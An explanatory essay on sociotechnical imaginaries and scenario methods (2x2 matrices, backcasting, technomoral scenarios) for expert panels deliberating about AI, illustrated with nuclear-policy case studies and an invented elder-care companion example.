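# Sociotechnical imaginaries and scenario-building in expert deliberation about how AI should serve human needs

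## What sociotechnical imaginaries and scenarios are

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about and that their institutions already act on. A scenario is a written description of a possible future, usually meant to help people discuss it or plan around it. The term "sociotechnical imaginary" comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another, while "scenario" comes from military and business planning. Both appear in debates about artificial intelligence, because arguing about what AI should do for people in twenty years involves arguing about what that future might look like.

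Sociotechnical imaginaries and scenarios differ in how they affect decisions, although writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. An imaginary, such as a government's settled belief about what AI is for, can shape budgets even if nobody has ever written it down, whereas a scenario, such as a two-page story for a workshop, has no influence until somebody reads it.

### The definition of an imaginary

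The idea of sociotechnical imaginaries grew out of a research project that began in July 2007 and compared the United States, South Korea and Germany. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling described a puzzle from South Korea in their project proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*. Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated cloning researcher, had fabricated results and violated ethical norms. Yet in one poll nearly 70 percent of South Koreans wanted to give his team a second chance, provided it really had home-grown technology for work with cloned human embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues thought people were judging the affair by what it meant for the country's technological and economic future, rather than being ignorant of the science or indifferent to the ethics.

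Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, and Sang-Hyun Kim published the first full statement of the concept two years later. *Containing the Atom* (2009) compared how the US and South Korean governments had handled nuclear power. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, so its task was "containment". The South Korean government pursued "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Their liability rules also differed. South Korea capped liability at about $6.2 million in 1975, and even after increases in 1987 and 2001 its limit stayed far below the US total of $10 billion.

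At this stage the concept applied to nations. The 2009 definition, which Richter (2026) reproduces in *Negotiating the future of AI*, describes imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that appear in a nation's scientific and technological projects. In 2015 Jasanoff replaced it in *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a book she edited with Kim. She redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology can produce and that supports science and technology in return. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) explain that the new definition made room for corporations, social movements and professional societies. The Harvard STS Program's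 *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* mentions IBM, Apple, the Gates Foundation, Greenpeace, medicine and law.

A sociotechnical imaginary is "collectively held." According to the Harvard STS Program, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real.

"Institutionally stabilised" means that organisations have built the vision into laws, budgets and routines, so that it lasts after its inventors' enthusiasm fades. South Korea is an unusually literal example. Jasanoff and Kim note that the authoritarian constitution President Park Chung Hee issued in 1972 included a new article on developing science and technology for the sake of the national economy.

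"Publicly performed" means that people act out the vision in public, through speeches, exhibitions, demonstrations and official plans. President Syngman Rhee's address to an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956 is one example.

The word "desirable" in the definition fits AI awkwardly, since so much of the discussion is about disaster. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) counts the existential-risk movement among the dominant groups of AI imaginaries. Its proponents warn of an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and press for research on aligning such systems and for containing them globally. On a strict reading of the definition, the imaginary is the safely contained technology rather than the apocalypse. In the American nuclear case, too, the fear of a runaway technology accompanied the picture of a state capable of controlling it.

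The definition doesn't specify how many people must share a vision, or how firmly an institution must commit to it, before it counts as a sociotechnical imaginary. In a chapter written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer, Richter complains that the concept is still vague in empirical work and that researchers apply it in very different ways. When a scholar claims to have found an imaginary, it is therefore worth checking the evidence for each part of the definition. The evidence that people actually share the vision is often the weakest.

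The concept of sociotechnical imaginaries builds on an older one, co-production. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, argued that the ways people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". For example, engineers cannot design a test that certifies an AI system as good enough to diagnose patients without some idea of what good care is and who may give it. Once hospitals rely on the test, it changes what they count as good care, so the knowledge and the social arrangement develop together. Jasanoff called co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting events, and denied that it was a theory with predictive power. According to the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, imaginaries help explain why some arrangements win support over others. Like co-production, the concept is better for making sense of what a country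 did than for predicting what it will do next.

Richter reports a comparison by Jascha Bareis and Katzenbach of national AI policies in the United States, China, France and Germany. These countries told remarkably similar stories about AI, but their imaginaries differed strikingly. This makes sense only if an imaginary includes the money, institutions and national purposes that governments attach to a story, as well as the story itself. Governments can therefore describe AI in nearly the same way while setting out to build different things.

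### Vanguard visions, expectations and fiction

Most published visions of the AI future have not become imaginaries. Stephen Hilgartner, another STS scholar, introduced the term "vanguard vision" in 2015 for a vision that a small group holds and the wider society has not adopted. The term fits two essays from late 2024 well. In *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, promised a leap in prosperity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

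In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) calls both essays vanguard visions, but also argues that the two companies are using them to construct sociotechnical imaginaries. The second claim needs more evidence than the first. Both essays are public and backed by powerful institutions, but Barkett studied their wording and acknowledges that this method cannot establish how readers received them. "Vanguard vision" is therefore the safer label for the essays, since the study does not show whether anyone outside the companies shares the vision.

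Some vanguard visions never become imaginaries. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study in Sweden by Christiansen and Carton of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the vision, but it found little resonance in society at large and did not become an imaginary. The same could happen to a vision written by a panel of AI experts.

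Expectations are narrower. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines them as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". An expectation is a specific claim about what a technology will be able to do, often made by people seeking something from their listeners, such as funding, attention or an alliance. The promise of AGI is one example. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how technology leaders and investors promoted the idea of a system that could perform every human intellectual task, and how such promises drew unprecedented investment and political attention.

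In Germany, "Industry 4.0" was a slogan for digitally connected manufacturing. Companies and trade associations used it to raise expectations about smoother processes and new products, and so to justify particular purchases. The slogan also evoked a much larger vision of Germany's industrial future and its place in the world. Hendriks and colleagues class the claims about processes and products as expectations and the larger vision as an imaginary. Barkett finds a similar pairing in the AI essays, where specific technical claims help make the civilisational vision believable.

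Expectations can fail, but they may already have raised money by then. The Expectations Network observes in *About the network* that early hype about new technologies is often vastly out of proportion to what follows.

Fiction is the easiest of the neighbouring concepts to distinguish from a sociotechnical imaginary, at least in principle, because an imaginary needs institutions committed to the future it describes and a film does not. HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is famous, but no ministry ever had a programme to build it. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017) notes that science fiction depicts social and technological change as closely related, which Jasanoff thinks many factual accounts of technology fail to do. Fiction may also supply material for an imaginary. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*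 identifies echoes of HAL, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and William Gibson's novels in current talk about machines that surpass human minds. These echoes don't prove influence, but it would be surprising if the people now building and regulating AI had learned nothing from the films they grew up with.

### Scenarios

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario as an account of a possible future situation that traces back to current events, trends and policies. Readers should be able to see how the present could lead to that situation, and to object at any step along the way.

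Scenario-building dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the air force. Planners had no series of past nuclear wars to learn from, so they had to reason from invented ones. Businesses later adopted the method, most famously the oil company Shell, whose planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil prices rose sharply, shortly before prices actually rose.

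Computer scientists came to scenario-building late. Barnett and colleagues searched the main digital library of computing research for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. An average of two such papers appeared each year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of them published in 2022 or later. The search also found considerable confusion about the word "scenario". Of the 436 papers that the reviewers discarded after reading the abstracts, 183 mentioned scenarios but were not about imagining futures. Often the "scenario" was a fixed set of conditions for a test, such as a road situation that a self-driving car might meet.

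Real scenarios also differ widely. The most useful way to sort them comes from Lena Börjeson and colleagues, who in 2006 distinguished three types by the question each answers. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", explorative scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?"

Suppose a health ministry wants to think about AI that reads medical scans. In a predictive scenario, the ministry would estimate how many hospitals will use such systems in ten years if present trends continue. In an explorative scenario, it might describe several different situations, such as one in which the systems work well but patients distrust them, and another in which hospitals stop training radiologists and then find they need them. In a normative scenario, it would start with a target, such as a reliable result for every patient within a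 day, and work backward to what would have to happen to get there, which planners call "backcasting". The three types also call for different methods, ranging from quantitative models to open discussion of values.

Barnett and colleagues include predictive scenarios among the three types they report, yet they also write that scenarios help people reflect on the uncertainties they face rather than predict the future. Many practitioners would agree with the second statement and consider all scenarios explorative or normative. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters because people can mistake an explorative scenario, which answers "What can happen?", for a forecast, which answers "What will happen?". A well-told story makes that mistake easy.

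### How scenarios and imaginaries meet

Imaginaries shape how people think about the future before they start discussing it. The Harvard STS Program describes imaginaries as less explicit and less goal-directed than policy agendas, and says elsewhere that they "naturalize certain ways of thinking" about possible worlds. An imaginary can feel like common sense to the people who share it. A scenario, by contrast, has authors and a date, so readers can see that someone made it. They can ask who wrote it and why, and they can write another.

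People who write scenarios are influenced by imaginaries too, however. A panel of doctors, engineers and lawyers might write three accounts of a hospital in 2040, one with excellent AI, one with mediocre AI and one with dangerous AI. In all three, a handful of private companies supply the AI. If nobody on the panel chose or noticed that feature, the scenarios repeat an imaginary while appearing to cover every possibility. Adding a fourth account, in which a public health service builds and owns the system, exposes the assumption. If the panel then decides that the fourth hospital is the one worth having, and says so, it challenges the imaginary. Which of these happens depends on who is on the panel and how they work. Barnett and colleagues quote the futures scholar Cynthia Selin, who holds that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when the people writing them aim for objectivity.

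The same text can also move from one category to another as more people adopt it. The panel's fourth account starts as a scenario. It becomes a vanguard vision if a few influential doctors take it up as their cause, and an imaginary if health services eventually budget for it and the public comes to expect it.

In 2022, Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins proposed that AI should take explicit account of human needs. They called on people from many fields, including philosophers, social workers and doctors, to join AI developers in constructing "imaginaries (or scenarios)" of how humans and AI might relate. The two terms differ greatly, although the brackets make them look interchangeable. A group of experts can write a scenario in an afternoon, but a vision they offer becomes an imaginary only if other people and their institutions adopt it.

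Whether the proposal is good depends on the answers to four questions. Do scenarios help experts from different fields understand one another? Do they distort their users' judgement? Do imagined futures change any decisions? Does the slogan that AI should serve human needs close the debate before the experts begin it?

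## The case for scenarios as a shared object of discussion

Experts from different fields often use the same word for different things. When an engineer calls a machine autonomous, she usually means that it acts without waiting for instructions. A geriatrician is more likely to use "autonomy" for a patient's ability to run her own life. A machine that is more autonomous in the engineer's sense could leave the patient with less control over her life. If the two sat on a committee together, they might agree that autonomy matters without noticing that they mean different things.

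People who run scenario exercises would give a committee a story about a single day in one old woman's flat. An engineer and a doctor can then argue about whether a machine should phone her daughter, and they don't need common definitions to do so. The computer scientist John Carroll, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, wrote in 1995 that scenarios are "meaningful to and discussable by users".

Practitioners also expect the argument to change its participants. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026), Chermack, Crawford and colleagues summarise the benefits reported in earlier research: scenario planning brings managers' assumptions about what is plausible into the open, changes how they think their world works, and increases trust between participants. All six authors work on the method, so they are sympathetic to it.

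A study by González and Heracleous concerns NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the outward-looking scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre carried on much as before. The integrator idea survived anyway, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry. It might have done so without the scenarios, since commercial spaceflight grew regardless. The study is also partly an insider's account, because the lead researcher had spent more than three decades at NASA. Still, the scenarios made the leaders defend a dominance they had taken for granted.

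### Cooperation without agreement

The best explanation of how such a story could work comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a representative collection of Californian animals and cared little about the theory. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping trips, and trappers wanted to be paid. The museum flourished despite these different aims, and Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

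These people shared a set of things they could all use, which Star and Griesemer called boundary objects. Several groups can work on a boundary object together while each understands it in its own way. It has to be flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. California was one. The collectors' maps showed trails, campsites and good places to find animals. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to mark ecological "life zones".

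A scenario can serve the same purpose as the outline. The old woman's age, her flat and the machine in it stay the same for everyone, and each expert fills in the rest with questions from their own field. Star and Griesemer observed that where different groups' uses of an object clash, the mismatches "become problems for negotiation". Suppose that in the scenario the machine detects one morning that the woman has not got out of bed. The doctor assumes that somebody then went to the flat. The engineer assumes that the machine sent an alert, which is the last thing her system does. When a third person asks who went, both discover that they had been relying on an arrangement nobody had made.

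The museum supports only part of the practitioners' claim, however. Grinnell gave his collectors strict rules for labelling specimens and taking notes, and these rules worked partly because they hid differences. Collectors had to know how to record an animal but never had to discuss why it mattered. A boundary object can therefore hide a disagreement for decades, which is fine for a museum but not for a panel that has to give advice about AI. Every expert could agree that "the machine improves her life" while understanding the sentence differently, and they would learn nothing from agreeing. The story needs details that make these interpretations conflict, and someone present has to ask about them.

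### The two-by-two matrix

The two-by-two matrix is the most widely used way of producing such stories. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, attributes it to Pierre Wack, who worked at Shell in the 1970s, while Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, attribute it to the consultant Jay Ogilvy. Both say that Peter Schwartz popularised it, and the 2007 review criticises organisations for then making it the default for all their scenario work.

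*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, sets out the procedure for civil servants. Participants first list driving forces, which are changes that could affect the subject. They consider political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes in turn, and word each one precisely, writing "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy", for example. They then sort the list by importance and certainty. Forces that are important and fairly certain need action now. Those that are important but uncertain are called "critical uncertainties", and participants should identify at least ten.

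The group uses these to make two axes, each running between opposite outcomes, such as high and low productivity growth. The axes should be independent, because if one largely determined the other, two of the four combinations would hardly be possible. Crossing the axes gives four worlds, and every participant helps to describe all of them, including how people work, shop and commute. The group also names the worlds and avoids giving the nicest name to the one it prefers.

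In the last stage, the group tests policies by asking how well each option would work in each of the four worlds. An option that works in all four can go forward, and one that works in none needs revision. If an option works in only some, the group can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. The toolkit allows only about two hours for the driving forces, four or five for the scenarios and up to two for the testing. The office's workshop script, *Scenarios*, gives a group 45 to 60 minutes to settle on the axes, which is a short time for a choice that shapes every later step.

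### An invented example: a companion for Mrs Novak

Suppose a health ministry asks a geriatrician, an economist, an engineer and a sociologist what it should do about AI companions for old people who live alone. Researchers do hold discussions of this kind. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, for instance, records a dialogue across several disciplines about how a robot might support elderly people.

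The panel's story is about Mrs Novak, who in 2040 is 83, lives alone in a third-floor flat and has begun to lose her memory. Her companion is a device with sensors in every room. It chats with her, reminds her to take her pills and can call for help.

The four experts list their driving forces. Population ageing is important but almost certain, so it goes into every scenario. The uncertain forces include how reliably the companion device detects a fall, whether courts will hold its maker liable for a missed one, how often people will still visit, and who will control what the device reports. The panel chooses the last two as its axes. On one axis, Mrs Novak has a visitor most days or hardly ever. On the other, either she or the insurer that pays for the device decides what it records and who receives the information. The economist objects that the axes are not independent, because an insurer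 with good data will cut the visits. The others point out that a law could set the number of visits regardless of what the insurer knows, and the panel keeps the axes.

**Mrs Novak gets many visits and is in control.** She falls in the kitchen, gets up unhurt and tells the companion not to mention it to her daughter. The geriatrician wants the fall reported, because a patient who has fallen once is more likely to fall again. The sociologist replies that Mrs Novak has always decided what her daughter knows. The engineer had planned to treat any clear instruction from the user as valid, but she learns from the geriatrician that someone with memory loss may be capable of making such a decision in the morning and incapable by evening.

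**Many visits, and the insurer is in control.** The data show that Mrs Novak walks steadily and takes her pills, so the insurer reduces her carer's visits from seven a week to four. The economist approves because the other three visits can go to someone else. The sociologist thinks the visits were the reason Mrs Novak got dressed. They disagree about whether a visit is a way to deliver care or part of the care itself. In a thesis on care robots, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), Landuyt finds a similar gap between the engineering pursuit of efficiency and the human relationships that care requires.

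**Mrs Novak gets few visits and is in control.** She talks to the companion for three hours every evening, says she isn't lonely and has given up her Thursday card game. The economist regards her choice as the best available evidence of what is good for her. The geriatrician distinguishes loneliness, a feeling, from isolation, a lack of contact, and worries about isolation even in a patient who feels fine. The sociologist wants to know what Mrs Novak would have chosen if her neighbour still called.

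**She gets few visits, and the insurer controls the companion.** Her memory is worse, and she thinks the companion's voice is her dead sister's. She eats better when she believes this. The insurer has set the device not to correct her, because this keeps her out of an expensive care home. The geriatrician has known kind nurses who went along with such beliefs and is inclined to allow it. The sociologist would trust a nurse to do this, because the nurse gains nothing by it, but would not trust the insurer. The engineer asks what rule she should build into the device, and nobody can give her one. This world is the least far-fetched of the four, since *From the need to responsible adoption of (integrated) Social Robotics* describes doctoral research on deception by social robots for people with dementia.

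The panel then tests three options.

| Option | Many visits, her control | Many visits, insurer's control | Few visits, her control | Few visits, insurer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a companion to everyone over 80 who lives alone | Some added safety | Safer, but visits fall | Eases loneliness, may deepen isolation | Her only company is on the insurer's terms |
| Let users switch off reporting to insurers | Changes nothing | Protects her privacy and perhaps her visits | Changes nothing | She may no longer understand the switch |
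| Guarantee a weekly visit with every companion | Changes little | Puts a floor under the cuts | Keeps one human contact | Somebody sees what the device is doing |

The weekly visit does best because it helps in three scenarios and does no harm in the fourth, so it can go forward if the ministry can find the carers. But the panel should be a little suspicious of this result, because it chose human visits as one of its axes. A panel that had chosen fall detection and legal liability would have written four different scenarios, and might never have thought of the weekly visit.

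### What two axes leave out

The most serious problem with the matrix is that it varies only two uncertainties. If a group has ten critical uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, there are 1,024 combinations, and the matrix shows four. The group usually fixes the other eight uncertainties at whatever values seem natural, which is how an imaginary gets into a scenario without anyone choosing to include it.

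Groups often try to keep the discarded forces by combining several into one axis. The Government Office for Science did this in its Net Zero Society project, which explored how British society might change by 2050. One axis, running from low to high "social cohesion and institutional trust", combined trust in government, businesses' willingness to meet emissions targets, and a shift from private to shared housing. This only works if they move together. The scenarios have no obvious place for a country whose citizens trust their government but prefer private housing.

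Practitioners know about this limitation. Libarynth's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, an online guide, says that cutting the list to two can create tension among participants but sometimes distils the core of the problem. It also says that the resulting scenarios tend to be caricatures of the present rather than radically new futures. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, a set of workshop instructions, suggests adding a third axis, which gives eight worlds, or using several matrices side by side. Practitioners can also reply that nobody can discuss 1,024 worlds, and that forces left off the axes can reappear as details in the stories.

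This is a good answer if the purpose is to help four experts understand what they disagree about, but a weaker one if the ministry wants to know whether its policy is safe. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the matrix for policy testing because it "ensures that policy direction is robust within a range of environments". But four environments are a small range, and the group testing the policy chose them. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, also found that interpretations of the matrix vary significantly even within one school of scenario planning.

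Some organisations in AI policy have moved to scenario methods with more dimensions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a full account of how it built its scenarios of advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors that could change major decisions and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. The nine included whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable alignment method exists, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict the most dangerous models. The team treated each factor as a yes-or-no question and combined the answers, a technique called morphological analysis.

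Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team narrowed these down by ruling out pairs and triplets of answers that made no sense together or didn't matter for policy. It decided, for example, that an all-out AI race between the United States and China was unrealistic unless AI was already accelerating AI research. Ruling out one such pair removes 128 combinations. The team then grouped the rest into about ten stories.

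Even with more dimensions, the centre left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers. That is a big omission for anyone deciding whether to permit such models. Most matrices don't include reasons for what was left out, but the centre wrote its reasons down, so a critic can find the omission and object to it.

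The centre also showed its drafts to 20 outside experts from academia, civil society and government, and one of their objections exposed an assumption. The drafts had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers thought that rival states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, and the team wrote both endings. The discussion was among specialists in fields such as AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance and national security, a narrower range than Mrs Novak's panel. The centre chose not to give its scenarios probabilities, a decision that forecasters would dispute.

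### Working backwards

The matrix produces explorative scenarios, whereas backcasting works back from a chosen target. The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting for overcoming "present bias", the habit of planning only from the current situation. FoAM's *Scenario Methods* describes backcasting as the most interesting way of working with normative scenarios.

The group first describes its target precisely enough to tell whether anyone has reached it. It then works backward, asking what would have to be in place just before each step, until it arrives at something a person could do now. Visioning, a related exercise in the government's toolkit, adds useful questions about which of these changes are within the group's control, who will lead the work, and who will lose by it.

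Mrs Novak's panel might choose the target that by 2040 every old person living alone who wants a companion has one, and nobody sees fewer people after getting it. To meet that target, insurers would have to stop counting the companion as a substitute for visits by about 2036. Regulators can't enforce such a rule without records, so care services would have to start recording visits by about 2032. The records will be useless unless everyone counts the same thing, so somebody must first decide whether a carer who drops off pills and leaves after three minutes has made a visit. The economist and the sociologist have argued about this before, but now they need an answer before the recording starts.

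Backcasting starts from a target, and experts from different fields may well not share one. If the panel had begun with backcasting, whoever drafted the target would have settled the question of visits before anyone had discussed it. It therefore makes sense to explore several futures first, then choose one and work backwards from it.

### When morals change along with the technology

The panel applied the moral standards of its own time to the companion in all four of Mrs Novak's worlds. This weakness is common in scenario studies. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, observes that they often treat moral beliefs as if technology could not affect them, and that they tend to describe societies in which nobody argues.

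In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) proposed correcting this with what is now usually called a technomoral scenario. They were interested in "soft impacts", such as changes in people's roles, responsibilities and identities, which assessments of health and safety tend to miss. Their example followed medical experiments on people in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030. An earlier paper, *Exploring techno-moral change*, imagined the arrival of an obesity pill.

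*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) sets out the method in three steps. The writers begin with the "moral landscape", meaning the technology and the current beliefs, practices and rules relevant to it. For Mrs Novak, these might include the beliefs that children should visit their parents and that what happens in her flat is her own business.

Next they use a catalogue of arguments people have made about earlier technologies to work out the likely controversy. The makers promise safety, but critics call the companion surveillance. The makers reply that she can switch it off, and the critics answer that people will blame her if she does and then falls.

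Finally, the writers judge which resolution is most plausible. They might decide that by 2040 people will see living alone at 83 without a companion much as they see driving without a seat belt, and that children who seldom visit will no longer feel guilty about it.

The panel may find that last detail chilling, while the people of 2040 see nothing wrong with it. Somebody then has to decide whose standards the ministry should use, and the method provides no way to do so. Brey similarly objects that a technomoral scenario predicts which moral issues people will argue about and how they will probably settle them, when an ethical assessment should ask which issues matter and how people ought to settle them. The public can overlook a serious problem because it can't see how the technology works. For example, it could easily miss the insurer's secret setting, which lets Mrs Novak go on believing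 in her sister.

Brey is right that such a scenario can't replace an ethical judgement, but it can give a panel something to judge. The third step is more dangerous, because a single plausible ending can make a moral change look inevitable. *Exploring techno-moral change* refers to alternative scenarios, in the plural, and Mrs Novak's panel would benefit from writing a second one. In it, a newspaper discovers the insurer's setting in 2033, and by 2040 people see a companion that reports to an insurer much as they see a stranger who opens their mother's post.

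## The case for examining imaginaries before building new ones

Dutch and Vietnamese planners met in Ho Chi Minh City in late 2010 to begin work on the Mekong Delta Plan. The Dutch consultants drew the scenario matrix, with climate change on one axis and economic growth on the other, because they considered these the two main sources of uncertainty. *Anthropology, STS, and the Politics of Imagination in Navigating Socio-Environmental Change*, an essay on the blog of CASTAC, a network of anthropologists who study technology, describes the meeting. A Vietnamese planner who thought the delta's future depended mainly on who owned the land could not have shown that on the matrix.

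Many STS scholars think something similar happens in every scenario exercise, even when nobody imposes the axes, because experts arrive with imaginaries. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* describes many elements of imaginaries as tacit and unwritten but very durable, so participants can't simply list theirs at the start.

Inviting people from several disciplines only partly solves this. Medicine, engineering and law each have their own imaginaries, according to the Harvard STS Program, so a doctor may well notice what an engineer takes for granted. But the two may share a national imaginary that neither has any reason to question. They could then mistake a belief they both brought with them for a conclusion they reached together. On this view, a panel should find out which futures its members and their institutions are already acting on before it writes new scenarios.

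### How to identify an imaginary

Analysts infer an imaginary from what people write, build and fight over, because nobody can observe it directly. They usually start with official texts, such as policy reports, parliamentary hearings, court opinions and speeches. The Harvard STS Program uses John F. Kennedy's moon speech as an example, because Kennedy described a kind of nation as well as a technical goal. Analysts look for recurring phrases about the country's character, the public good, and who is responsible when things go wrong.

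Official texts mostly record what elites imagine, so analysts also study films and advertisements, interview people, and watch them at work in several places. Public controversies especially help analysts learn what less powerful people imagine, because protests leave a record of views that ministries would not have written down. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, likewise recommends checking several methods against one another.

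Comparing countries matters most, because an assumption that everyone in a country shares is hard to see from inside it. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study by Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff of three countries that set out to copy the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's approach to innovation. Britain confined it to a cluster around Cambridge University, Portugal built a nationwide network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore used it to form global alliances that would make up for its small size. An analyst who looked only at Portugal might have thought that the approach required a national network.

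Jasanoff also proposed four phases in the life of an imaginary: origins, embedding, resistance and extension. It originates with an individual or a small group, usually from an elite. It becomes embedded when people tie it to laws, objects and habits. IBM and Cisco, for instance, promoted the "smart city" by linking it to a story that cities were in crisis and technology would save them. Resistance often follows. In one study of energy policy, supporters of coal promised secure domestic supplies and economic growth, while opponents answered with a vision of a just and democratic energy transition. Finally, people extend the imaginary to new places, changing it as they go. After the Second World War, Austrians reworked foreign visions of nuclear energy to suit a peaceful, neutral country.

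The phases are a useful checklist of evidence to look for, but imaginaries need not follow them. According to the summary of the scheme in the British Society for Literature and Science's review, resistance doesn't always occur. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, questions the sequence and asks how much people who supposedly share an imaginary differ among themselves. The scheme also has no phase for an imaginary's decline. Hendriks and colleagues mention a proposal by Sippel and Visser to study how imaginaries lose their appeal and what they then leave behind in the landscape.

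### Nuclear power in two countries

*Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim's comparison of the United States and South Korea, is still the model for this kind of research. It draws on presidential speeches, laws, agency reports, declassified documents, Supreme Court decisions and Korean newspapers. It leaves out popular culture and images, which Jasanoff and Kim also considered important.

The American vision of "containment" covered much more than the concrete around a reactor. Three of the court decisions they cite fit it well, because in each the judges accepted that the state had the danger under control. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a legal limit on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. In 1983 it ruled that regulators need not consider the psychological harm that people near Three Mile Island feared from the restart of the plant's undamaged reactor. That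 year it also let regulators assume, when licensing plants, that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful.

South Korean leaders, by contrast, treated nuclear technology as a means of building the nation. In January 1947, before the republic existed, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* ran a series of columns called "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". President Rhee was also interested in weapons, and in 1957 he asked a leading physicist whether the country could build an atomic bomb. Under President Park, who took power in 1961, science served economic growth, and "atoms for development" became part of how the state worked.

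Jasanoff and Kim use this difference to explain how each country responded to nuclear accidents and to the growth of the anti-nuclear movement. The South Korean government generally treated public fear as an obstacle to a programme that would go ahead anyway. When the safety of two planned reactors became a public issue in 1988, the science ministry invited international experts to review them to calm the public. Later, when the government needed a region to accept nuclear waste, it responded to people's fear of nuclear power by offering more development, promising a $300 million subsidy, $8.5 million a year in fees and the headquarters of the national nuclear company.

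An international project planned to supply North Korea with reactors of a South Korean design. Many activists in the South welcomed it, even though they opposed their government and either opposed nuclear power or sympathised with those who did. They expected the reactors to ease tension between the two states and hardship in the North. Money and state power don't explain this support very well, because the activists had little of either at stake. A shared belief that reactors help a nation recover would explain it, but so would an ordinary wish for peace.

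Other evidence is much weaker. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani had studied ten years of American media coverage, a period that included Three Mile Island, and found that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared. This counts against the view that Americans associated reactors with the bomb. Jasanoff and Kim called the finding misleading and cited a Google image search that returned about 40,800 mushroom clouds. But a search made some thirty years later is little evidence of what newspaper readers had in mind in 1979. They also cited the historian Spencer Weart's suggestion that the association can be real without being explicit, which may be true but is very hard to disprove.

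The study also relies mostly on the words of presidents, judges and officials, so it is better evidence of what governments imagined than of what their populations imagined. A later study, *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents of Buan, a rural South Korean town where the government tried to put a waste repository between 2003 and 2005. The residents' own visions stayed marginal, and decision-makers in effect shut those visions out. In Buan, at least, the national imaginary prevailed even though not everyone shared it.

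### Two essays by AI executives

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, February 2026) applies this way of reading to Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essays appeared within weeks of each other, but Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, and the two men run competing companies with different attitudes to risk. Barkett argues that if the essays still work in the same way, personality and company strategy can't be the whole explanation.

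Barkett finds four "rhetorical operations" in both Amodei's and Altman's writing. The first is "self-exemption", in which a writer rejects the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts the elimination of most cancer and an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good. The example from Altman is less convincing, because conceding that the story "will not be entirely positive" admits a risk but doesn't reject the role of prophet.

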